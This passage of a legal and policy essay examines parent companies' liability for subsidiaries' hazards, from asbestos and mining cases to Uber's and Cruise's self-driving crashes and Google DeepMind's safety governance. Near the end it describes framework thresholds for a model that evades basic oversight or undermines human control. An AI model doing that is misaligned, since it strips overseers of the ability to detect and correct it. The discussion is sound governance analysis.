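2. **The parent has, or ought to have, superior knowledge of some aspect of health and safety in the industry.** The subsidiary had a works doctor and a safety committee. Cape had Smither's research, a central laboratory, a chief chemist who worked on suppressing dust, and far more money.
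3. **The subsidiary's system of work is unsafe, and the parent knows this or ought to.** Cape accepted that the system was unsafe. The trial judge found that Cape was fully aware of the problem, since it had run the same factory with the same open sides.
4. **The parent knows, or ought to foresee, that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.** The direct evidence was thinnest here. But Cape gave the subsidiary instructions about its products and had to approve its capital spending, and as far as the court knew the subsidiary complied. The court accepted that a habit of intervening in production or funding could be enough, even if the parent had never intervened in safety.

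Cape therefore had a duty either to advise its subsidiary on how to protect the workers or to make sure that the subsidiary protected them. Cape was receiving reports of illness but giving the subsidiary no advice about the dust.

Cape argued that shared directors and control over spending were normal in any group and should not count against it. The court replied that groups vary too much for anyone to say what is normal. Cape also said that Smither's job was to pass on medical information, not to keep factories safe. Cape may have seen the job that way, but that doesn't explain why the information didn't reach the people who could have enclosed the factory. The court had to infer much from old letters and minutes because the only live witness was a former medical adviser aged 89.

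Two years later, in *Thompson v The Renwick Group* (2014), the Court of Appeal found no such duty and rejected a claim by a man who had handled asbestos for a haulage company. As far as the evidence showed, the parent only held shares in other companies, so it had no superior knowledge on which anyone could rely.

### Vedanta, Shell and the group safety manual

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), villagers in Zambia said that toxic discharges from a copper mine had polluted their water and land. A subsidiary of Vedanta, a mining group with its parent in London, ran the mine. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, intervened in, controlled, supervised or advised on the management of the activity. It treated the four conditions in *Chandler* as examples of when a duty can arise, not as a test that every claimant must pass.

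Vedanta's published report on how it oversaw environmental standards across the group became evidence against it. The court explained that group-wide policies can make a parent responsible in several ways. A policy may contain a mistake that every subsidiary then copies. The parent may go beyond writing the policy and train the subsidiary's staff or enforce the rules. Or it may tell the public that it supervises its subsidiaries when it does not, and that failure to supervise can itself be the fault.

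*Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills from pipelines operated by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary. The Court of Appeal had thought that a parent company could not owe a duty to people near one subsidiary because it set mandatory standards for the whole group. The Supreme Court rejected this limit and allowed the case to proceed. It relied partly on internal documents showing that Shell managed safety and environmental matters along business lines that crossed company boundaries, much as BP did at Texas City.

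Both rulings were about whether English courts could hear the claims, so the judges had to decide only whether the parents might be liable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

Jackson (2021), in *The Case for Eco-Liability*, reads *Okpabi* as demanding more of claimants, because the court distinguished controlling a company from managing it in practice. In context, the distinction seems to help claimants. A parent that shares in managing one activity, such as a pipeline, may owe a duty concerning that activity even if the subsidiary runs everything else. Jackson is more convincing when he asks what happens if a parent issues a policy with a disclaimer that it will not supervise anyone, or if a subsidiary deliberately ignores the policy. Neither ruling settled these questions.

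### BHP and the Fundão dam

The Fundão dam in south-eastern Brazil held tailings, the waste left after iron ore extraction. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture in which the mining groups BHP and Vale each owned half. The dam collapsed on 5 November 2015, releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied waste that killed 19 people, according to O'Farrell's High Court judgment in *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited and BHP Group Limited*. More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in London.

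Samarco had built part of the dam from sandy tailings. Loose sand full of water can suddenly behave like a liquid, so such a dam needs good drainage. The main drains had failed by 2009, and their replacement left everything below it undrained. As Samarco raised the dam, the added weight squeezed the soft mud inside it sideways, and the sand above lost its support. In August 2014 one of the slopes failed, but Samarco kept raising the dam without properly analyzing its stability.

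Such an analysis produces a simple ratio:

factor of safety = strength resisting collapse ÷ forces driving it

At 1.0 the two are equal and the dam is on the verge of failing. O'Farrell concluded that an analysis would have given a figure below 1.5, and that it was "inconceivable" that anyone would then have decided to keep raising the dam.

Information about Samarco could reach BHP by several routes. Fraser (2026) quotes O'Farrell's main findings in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, the Court of Appeal's decision on BHP's request to appeal. BHP had representatives on Samarco's board and committees, and its own Iron Ore Brazil team was "involved in the activities of Samarco at every level", including detailed operations. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group*, BHP had planned and carried out technical as well as financial audits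 of Samarco since at least 2013. Hill Dickinson's *English High Court holds BHP liable for Brazilian environmental law breach* adds that BHP followed up the audits' findings through a General Management Committee. Browne Jacobson also reports that O'Farrell took August 2014 as the time by which BHP knew or ought to have known of the danger.

BHP objected that nobody had shown it some of the technical documents the judge relied on. Fraser answered that BHP's staff could have learned their contents from conversation. This is reasonable when the same people sit on committees at both companies, but it also makes it hard for a parent company to prove afterwards what it did not know.

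Nobody had produced the most important piece of information, a stability analysis after the slope failure, whereas the warnings at Bhopal and Texas City existed but were lost on their way up. BHP pointed out that independent engineers had reported before the collapse that the dam was stable, so their reviews falsely reassured everyone who read them. But BHP's own engineering expert agreed that the slope failure should have prompted a stability analysis, and that raising the dam without one was imprudent. The finding that BHP ought to have known therefore mostly means that it should have made sure somebody did the analysis.

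O'Farrell's judgment of 14 November 2025 held BHP liable under Brazilian law on two grounds:

- **Liability without fault.** Brazil's environmental law makes a polluter of anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for an activity that damages the environment. She found that BHP and Vale had in practice controlled and operated Samarco.
- **Negligence.** By taking on the assessment and management of the dam's risks, BHP had acquired a legal duty to avoid causing harm through carelessness, and it had breached that duty.

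She also rejected the argument that Brazilian company law gives controlling shareholders a duty to the surrounding community that could support the negligence claim, so BHP's involvement mattered more than its shareholding. Because she applied Brazilian law, her conclusions do not change the English duty of care. In *BHP liable in landmark £36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster*, Macfarlanes nevertheless expects companies to take note of how she treated BHP's use of its shareholder powers.

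In court, BHP said that Samarco ran the dam and that BHP's role was ordinary shareholder oversight. It also said that engineers did not widely recognise the squeezing mechanism, so nobody could have foreseen the collapse. Outside court, it has argued that the English case duplicates compensation in Brazil. Business Day's *BHP legal woes deepen after UK high court ruling* (2025) quotes the company's claim that more than 610,000 people had received payments there, including about 240,000 of the English claimants.

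BHP has no ordinary way left to challenge the finding of liability. The Straits Times' *BHP refused permission to appeal UK judgment over 2015 Brazil dam collapse* reported the High Court's refusal in January 2026. The Court of Appeal also refused in May, finding "ample evidence" for O'Farrell's conclusion that BHP was a polluter. BHP's one remaining appeal, which O'Farrell allowed, is about interest on legal costs. Malay Mail's *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability* (2026) says that a trial on damages should begin in April 2027. Parreiras (2026), in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*, reports that in November 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed to hear a separate appeal, unrelated to BHP's liability, about which law firm should represent 442,000 of the claimants. The two sides have spent over £300 million on the English case,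 and the court has not yet assessed any damages more than ten years after the collapse.

### Directors who never asked

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, the state's courts have held directors liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so injured people cannot use it to claim compensation. Shareholders normally sue on the company's behalf.

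*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to physical safety. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had known of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company had to follow food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough, because following regulations in the factories did not ensure that the board saw the test results.

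The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021, after two 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers chose whether to tell directors about safety, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. The judge allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

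In both cases the courts were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, and they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Shareholders who go to trial also have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. A board with a mediocre reporting system would probably not be held liable.

The duty is also less useful in a large group. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. A parent with fifty subsidiaries could argue that a hazard at one of them was not central to the group, even if it could kill thousands of people. The subsidiary's own directors may owe the duty too, but if the parent owns all the shares, it is the only shareholder that could complain.

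### Does liability reward ignorance?

Critics of rules like those in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* say that they punish the wrong parents. A parent that sends engineers to its subsidiaries gives claimants evidence of involvement, while one that collects dividends and asks no questions gives them very little. Jackson makes this argument. He warns that *Okpabi* encourages parents to keep subsidiaries independent and that centralising environmental authority could invite a lawsuit. His evidence is weak. He cites a study as linking independent subsidiaries to higher carbon emissions, but its title refers to the EPA's inventory of toxic chemicals, which doesn't measure carbon. Even if there were such a link, it wouldn't show that parents kept subsidiaries independent because they feared liability.

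Another error in the argument is to equate having a duty with breaching it. Under English law an involved parent is liable only if it fails to take reasonable care. If Smither had told the Uxbridge managers to enclose the factory, and Cape had paid for the walls, Cape would have owed Chandler the same duty and fulfilled it.

How much this matters depends on the rule. The invented plant in the study of limited liability has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million. The subsidiary can pay only $20 million, leaving $80 million unpaid. Suppose the parent's specialists could halve the chance of an accident by getting involved, but courts would still hold an involved parent liable after one accident in four. Leaving aside the cost of the specialists and the loss of the subsidiary itself, the parent's expected damages each year would be as follows.

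| Rule | Distant parent | Involved parent |
|---|---|---|
| Only an involved parent has a duty, and it pays only if at fault | $0 | $0.2 million |
| As above, but a distant parent also pays after half of accidents because it ought to have known | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Only an involved parent pays, whether or not it was at fault | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Every parent pays, whether or not it was at fault | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |

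The first row shows the critics' complaint and the second shows the answer to it. In *Chandler*, "ought to have known" or similar wording appears in every condition except the first, so a parent in the same industry cannot avoid liability by closing its laboratory and cancelling its inspections. A court can consider what a competent company with the parent's resources would have found out. In the example, a distant parent is worse off than an involved one if courts hold, after more than one in eight accidents, that it ought to have known of the hazard.

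But these words help only if the court finds some reason for the parent to have looked. Cape was in the asbestos business, and BHP was in mining and had taken on the dam's risks. The parent in *Thompson* had neither expertise nor involvement, so it owed no duty of care, and an investment company that buys a chemical plant today could arrange its affairs in the same way. The gap is narrower than the critics suggest, but it remains for owners who know least about the hazard. The court in *Vedanta* narrowed it a little further by holding parents to their public claims, though a cautious parent can make fewer of them.

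The critics' case is strongest when a parent can be liable without fault. O'Farrell counted BHP's audits and risk management among the reasons for treating it as responsible for the dam, and under liability without fault even excellent audits would have been no defence. This resembles the third row of the table, although O'Farrell also considered ownership and investment under the Brazilian test. A parent's lawyer could still conclude from the judgment that fewer audits would be safer.

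In the last row, the parent no longer gains that advantage by staying out of its subsidiary's affairs. Jackson favours a law of roughly this kind. He discusses a model bill from the Chancery Lane Project under which a parent would commit an offence if its subsidiary caused gross environmental damage, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover. The parent would have a defence if it could prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent the damage. It would therefore need evidence of its involvement to defend itself, whereas under the present rules the same evidence can help the claimants. The bill does not define "gross", and its effect would depend heavily on whether courts accepted a written procedure as adequate or checked whether anyone had followed it.

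## Self-driving car units of Uber and General Motors

Two accidents with self-driving cars left far better records than the old letters and minutes in *Chandler*, because the cars logged what their sensors detected and the companies' staff wrote to each other about much of what happened. On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco and seriously injured her.

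ATG had never properly assessed the danger its tests posed to people on the road. At Cruise, more than a hundred employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, but the company failed to mention it to several of the officials it briefed that day.

### What Uber's software could not recognise

ATG was one of Uber's six divisions, so information from it could reach Uber's board without passing between companies. The division was developing software to drive Volvo cars along mapped routes, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

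The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using its type and earlier positions. But it did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it also discarded the object's earlier positions.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle for about a second. It never classified her as a pedestrian. After each change it had no record of her earlier movement, so it mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

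Even then the car did not brake hard. ATG was worried about false alarms, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, in case the danger was not real or the operator took over. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

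The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and ATG's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. The NTSB also estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

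### The risk assessment that nobody made

ATG employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for this alongside other duties, and had no experience in safety management.

ATG's trainers and operators knew about jaywalkers. The training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. But nobody had the job of comparing what the trainers knew about pedestrians with what the programmers knew about the software.

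Nobody assessed the combined effect of the missing safeguards either. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but ATG turned it off whenever ATG's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, ATG also went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two.

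An invented example shows why someone needed to consider these decisions together. Suppose the software fails to avoid a pedestrian 1,000 times. The operator misses 10% of these dangers, a second operator misses half of what the first misses, and the Volvo's braking fails in 20% of the remaining cases.

Collisions with all three safeguards = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 10

Without the Volvo's braking there would be 50 collisions, and without the second operator there would be 20. Without both, there would be 100. If the remaining operator also got bored and missed 30% of the dangers, there would be 300. The NTSB's evidence makes boredom a realistic assumption, since people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and an operator working alone has no colleague in the next seat to remind them. An engineer who turned off the braking could reasonably have counted on the operators,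 and a manager who removed an operator could have counted on the software.

### What Uber's board could have asked

Directors could have found some of these problems without understanding the software, by asking who was in charge of safety, why the cars now carried only one operator, and how often anyone checked that operators were watching the road. ATG had a camera facing the driver's seat in each car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

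Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it recorded only the violations, so it could not say how many checks it had made. Eighteen violations would be alarming in 50 checks but a good record in 50,000. A board that took its Delaware oversight duty seriously might have noticed that ATG could not tell it how often checks found violations.

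A better reporting line would have had less effect on the software problem. ATG had not worked out the combined risk of its design and its missing safeguards, so it could not have reported that risk to Uber's directors.

### Uber's reforms and the sale of ATG

ATG stopped testing on public roads after the crash, conducted an internal review and commissioned an outside one. When it resumed testing nine months later, in December 2018, it limited the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. ATG's engineers had also changed their radar's frequency and worked with Volvo to rank the braking commands, so the Volvo's emergency braking no longer had to be turned off.

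ATG also created a safety department under an experienced manager and moved the training and operational safety teams into it. These teams no longer answered to the people running the tests, which is close to what Andrew Hopkins recommends. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Uber set up an advisory board of outside safety experts.

The largest reform was a safety management system, a method used in aviation. It has four parts: written safety policies, a procedure for finding and reducing risks, regular checks that the safeguards work, and training to make safety part of everyone's job. ATG expected to finish it in 2024.

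ATG reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, its new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weak evidence, because the company had studied that crash in detail while changing the software. The NTSB thought the changes to the organisation might do the most good in the long run. But in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, so nobody could see how the completed system would have worked at Uber.

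### Who at Cruise knew about the dragging

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of its holding company in 2023. After the San Francisco accident, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

Another driver had hit the woman and thrown her in front of the Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified this as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over while she was underneath it. The table shows how the news passed through Cruise and to officials. The DMV is the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the driverless cars.

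| Time | Inside Cruise | Outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Late on 2 October | A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and had some understanding of the dragging | Reporters wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision |
| 3 October, 3.45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted the news in a chat channel with 77 members | |
| 6.00 to 7.30 a.m. | More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting that discussed it, and senior leaders then discussed it separately | Staff went on telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately |
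| 10.30 a.m. | The team briefing NHTSA had prepared an answer about the dragging | The video cut out and nobody mentioned the dragging, but Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 p.m. |
| 11.30 a.m. | The chief legal officer, by his own account, did not yet know | Nobody mentioned it to the DMV |
| 2.37 p.m. | The paralegal who wrote the first report to NHTSA said that he did not know | The report left it out |
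| 3.30 p.m. | Two of the four employees at a meeting with city officials saw the full video for the first time | The officials noticed the movement, and Cruise confirmed it |
| 10 October | The paralegal found no updates to add | The second report to NHTSA also left it out |
| 24 October | Cruise's leaders tried to prevent a suspension | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise described the dragging publicly |
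| 3 November | GM had urged fuller disclosure | The third report to NHTSA included it |

News of the dragging took just over six hours to reach the emergency chat channel, and some of the people who most needed it still did not get it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says that some of those briefing regulators learned of the dragging "on the fly", while watching the video with them. A similar gap affected the second report to NHTSA. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates at all, and no lawyer checked the report.

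Other Cruise employees knew about the car's second movement and did not mention it to regulators. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "Biggest issue candidly". The team planned to show the full video and wait for questions. When the connection failed and NHTSA did not ask about the movement, the team did not raise it, and someone later marked it "[Not discussed]" in their notes. The DMV meeting went much the same way, except that the DMV says Cruise never showed it the end of the video. Most of the Cruise employees who attended disagree.

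Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and an obsession with correcting the press. The afternoon meeting with city officials gives this conclusion some support, since the video played properly and Cruise answered the officials' questions truthfully. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In its own statement about the findings, Cruise applied the conclusion only to the oral briefings.

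Cruise's written reports are harder to defend, because bad internet connections cannot explain what they left out, and NHTSA's rules explicitly require companies to report what happened after a crash. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in return for a suspended prosecution.

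Cruise's silence mattered for other pedestrians too. On the afternoon of 3 October, its safety and engineering teams asked whether the cars should stop running until the software was repaired. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify stopping them. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cars with the same fault stayed on the road in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the DMV intervened. Cruise later recalled 950 driving systems. The DMV might have acted sooner if Cruise had explained the dragging at their first meeting, although NHTSA had the full video that afternoon and did not open an investigation until 16 October.

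### When General Motors learned

Quinn Emanuel did not report when GM first heard about the dragging. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention GM's, although GM was also its client. The firm wrote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM".

Forbes reported on 6 October that a local politician said the car had dragged the woman, so an attentive GM executive could have known by then. GM almost certainly knew by 24 October, when Cruise itself published the fact. The first conversation with GM that Quinn Emanuel describes took place by 1 November. Cruise's chief legal officer then asked to see the first report to NHTSA. One of his lawyers thought the next report did not need to mention the dragging, but GM pressed again and Cruise included it. GM thus did the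 opposite of Toyota's head office, which had made its American staff withhold facts from the same regulator. But the DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits.

In November 2023 GM put Craig Glidden, its top lawyer, in charge of much of Cruise's administration, and he soon became one of Cruise's two presidents. Vogt resigned, and 11 employees who had some involvement in the briefings left. GM executives already sat on Cruise's board, but an executive working inside Cruise can read its reports to regulators before they go out. Glidden's appointment gave GM better information and more control, but it did not give Cruise an independent safety board, since he came from its majority owner.

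Fortune (2024) reported that GM was cooperating with federal authorities in January 2024. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, citing the cost and growing competition, and moved Cruise's technical work into GM's own driver-assistance program. That decision does not show whether Glidden's appointment had made Cruise safer or more open.

### Not knowing and not telling

The two units needed different help. Uber's ATG needed someone to work out what could go wrong and who would be there to prevent it. Engineers at General Motors' Cruise had graphed the car's movements by noon on the day after the accident, but the company had nobody with both the duty to tell regulators and the authority to overrule colleagues who preferred to wait until regulators asked.

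The contrast is partly due to the investigators looking for different things. The NTSB investigated why the Uber crash happened, while Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told officials after its crash and left the safety of the cars to engineers. Cruise had evidently not prepared its software for a person trapped under the car, so an investigation like the NTSB's might have found that Cruise had also failed to identify its hazards. A search of Uber's internal messages might have revealed warnings about jaywalkers that nobody passed on.

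The cases are evidence that AI developers inside larger companies cannot rely on skilled engineers and detailed logs to prevent either failure. They do not show how common these failures are. They also do not show whether having an owner makes the failures more likely, because ATG was a division of Uber, Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors, and neither investigation compared them with an independent developer.

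A car crash also makes a hazard unusually easy to see. It has a victim and a location, and the car's logs help investigators reconstruct it. If a general-purpose AI model gives someone dangerous help, the developer may never hear of the harm or be able to trace it to the model. The developer therefore needs the work ATG neglected even more than ATG did, because it may have no known accident to learn from.

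## Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, the general-purpose AI models that Google builds into its search engine and advertising products. Unlike Uber's ATG before the Tempe crash, the lab has published rules for testing what its models could do before they hurt anyone. The rules cover the tests in some detail but give little idea of who receives the results. In August and September 2026, Google replaced the lab's leader and moved one of its safety teams to another part of the company.

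### A subsidiary without employees

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and not a company itself. Google formed it in 2023 by merging the London laboratory DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

Alphabet also has a British subsidiary called DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that it earned £1,325 million that year, all of it from research and development for other companies in the group. The people who work for it are employed by other Alphabet companies. Its two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, do not run the lab. According to the accounts, the 2023 merger had no impact on the company's operations, which is possible only because the company is distinct from the working organisation.

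In 2015 an Irish company, Google Ireland Holdings, directly owned DeepMind Technologies. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, which republishes data from the British company register, now lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the company in control. The 2024 accounts also name Google LLC as an intermediate parent, so at least two companies stand between DeepMind Technologies and Alphabet.

These layers probably matter less than they did at Union Carbide or Cape. The researchers don't work for the subsidiary, and Google releases the Gemini models under its own name. Someone harmed by Gemini would have less need than David Chandler did to show that a parent company was involved in its subsidiary's safety. Company law also doesn't stop a tester in London from telling an executive in California about a dangerous result. For tracing safety information, Google DeepMind is best treated as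 a division, like ATG, and the relevant boundaries are between departments.

### Three attempts at separate oversight

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's members or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever considered a hazard or stopped anything. DeepMind Technologies' *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) record that the founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also resigned as company directors on 24 January 2014, the day Yi and two others were appointed. Such resignations are ordinary after a purchase, but they meant that any control the founders kept depended on their jobs and on Google's promises.

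The outside reviewers of DeepMind Health left a better record. The unit made an app that warned hospital staff about kidney injuries, for which a London hospital trust gave it the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to examine its work. The panel commissioned its own checks and published reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the app's team would join Google. It said the panel suited a British unit but was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended.

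The reviewers had authority over only one unit, and that authority lapsed when the parent company moved the unit. Google could therefore end their work without a dispute. BP's refinery monitor was similarly limited, since his job covered the refineries but not the wells.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. One idea had been to adopt a structure used by nonprofits, on the reasoning that a single company should not control such powerful AI.

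Legal autonomy would have made it easier for DeepMind to refuse a launch that Google wanted. It could also have left Alphabet knowing less about the lab, a risk General Motors took with Cruise. An autonomous DeepMind would have needed some duty to report to Alphabet, as well as the power to refuse launches.

### From a test result to a release

Google's current rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and how it responds to the results. Google published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*).

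The main thresholds are five Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when it could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. Three cover misuse of a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to mount cyberattacks, or to manipulate people on a large scale. The other two cover AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" its undermining human control.

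Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, to give itself time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it solves 16 of 20 test problems, and that the alert threshold is 12. Google assesses a model that solves 11, which triggers no alert. If the next model it assesses solves 14, the alert comes in time. If that model solves 16 instead, it has already reached the critical level when Google gets the alert. The margin is enough only while models gain no more than four problems between assessments. If progress speeds up, the framework allows Google to test more often or lower the alert threshold.

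It also allows Google to raise the threshold. When a model sets off an alert, Google writes a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the threshold. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but somebody other than the model's developers should check the decision.

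The table follows the framework through the main events that lead to a review.

| Event | What Google does | Who decides, according to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google prepares a new frontier model for its first outside release | Assesses its dangerous capabilities | Not stated |
| A model crosses an alert threshold | Analyses the risk, with outside experts if needed, and writes a response plan | Not stated |
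| A model reaches a critical or tracked level | Adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. At a critical level it also writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | "The appropriate governance function" must accept the risk before release |
| News after the release materially changes a safety case | Submits the new version for review | The appropriate governance function |
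| A model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Aims to share information with governments | Not stated |
| A year has passed since the last review | Reviews the framework and its own compliance | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

The governance function is free to approve a release to a few trusted testers without a full assessment of the model's capabilities. It may also take other companies' models into account, so if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little danger. This may be correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

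The rules on use inside Google depend on the danger. Safeguards against use for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation are required only for outside release. For the thresholds about AI research and human control, high-risk uses by Google's own staff also need approval, because a model that escapes oversight could do harm without leaving the company. The framework counts Google, not Alphabet, as the inside. A release to a sister company such as Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery business DeepMind spun out in 2021, would therefore seem to count as external.

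### The safety councils

Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, named the bodies that might review and approve response plans. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists three: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how Google carried out the plans. The framework joined the three names with "and/or", so a plan might go to one council or to all of them.

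Version 3.1 of the framework names no council. Its short, one-paragraph governance section promises clear responsibilities and mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stricter security but calls the governance section "thin". It objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

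In 2025 Google DeepMind said that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Legg led the AGI Safety Council. Google does not appear to have published a full list of members for either council. Both councils are internal, so their members work for the organisation whose models they review. The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google rather than the lab, which may give it more distance from the people building Gemini.

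Google may have left out the councils' names so that it can rearrange them without publishing a new framework each time, so the omission does not prove that the councils have lost power. But when a framework requires approval from an unnamed "function", outsiders cannot tell whether the right body approved it, or whether Google skipped a body that would have objected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lacked clear decision authority and independent audits.

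### What reaches Alphabet's board

The best public description of what Alphabet's directors hear about DeepMind comes from the subsidiary. DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement that British law requires, says that managers give the Alphabet board relevant information on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance matters, and that this information "is shared with the Company's directors", meaning DeepMind's two directors. In most of the groups described so far, by contrast, a subsidiary's managers inform their own board and the parent hears later, if at all.

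This is a short route to the top, with fewer handovers than BP had between Texas City and London. It is less clear what gets reported this way, because "compliance matters" could include a model crossing an alert threshold, or only questions of tax and data protection. The framework describes how a dangerous test result would reach a governance function, but not how it would get from there to Alphabet's board, which the framework does not mention at all.

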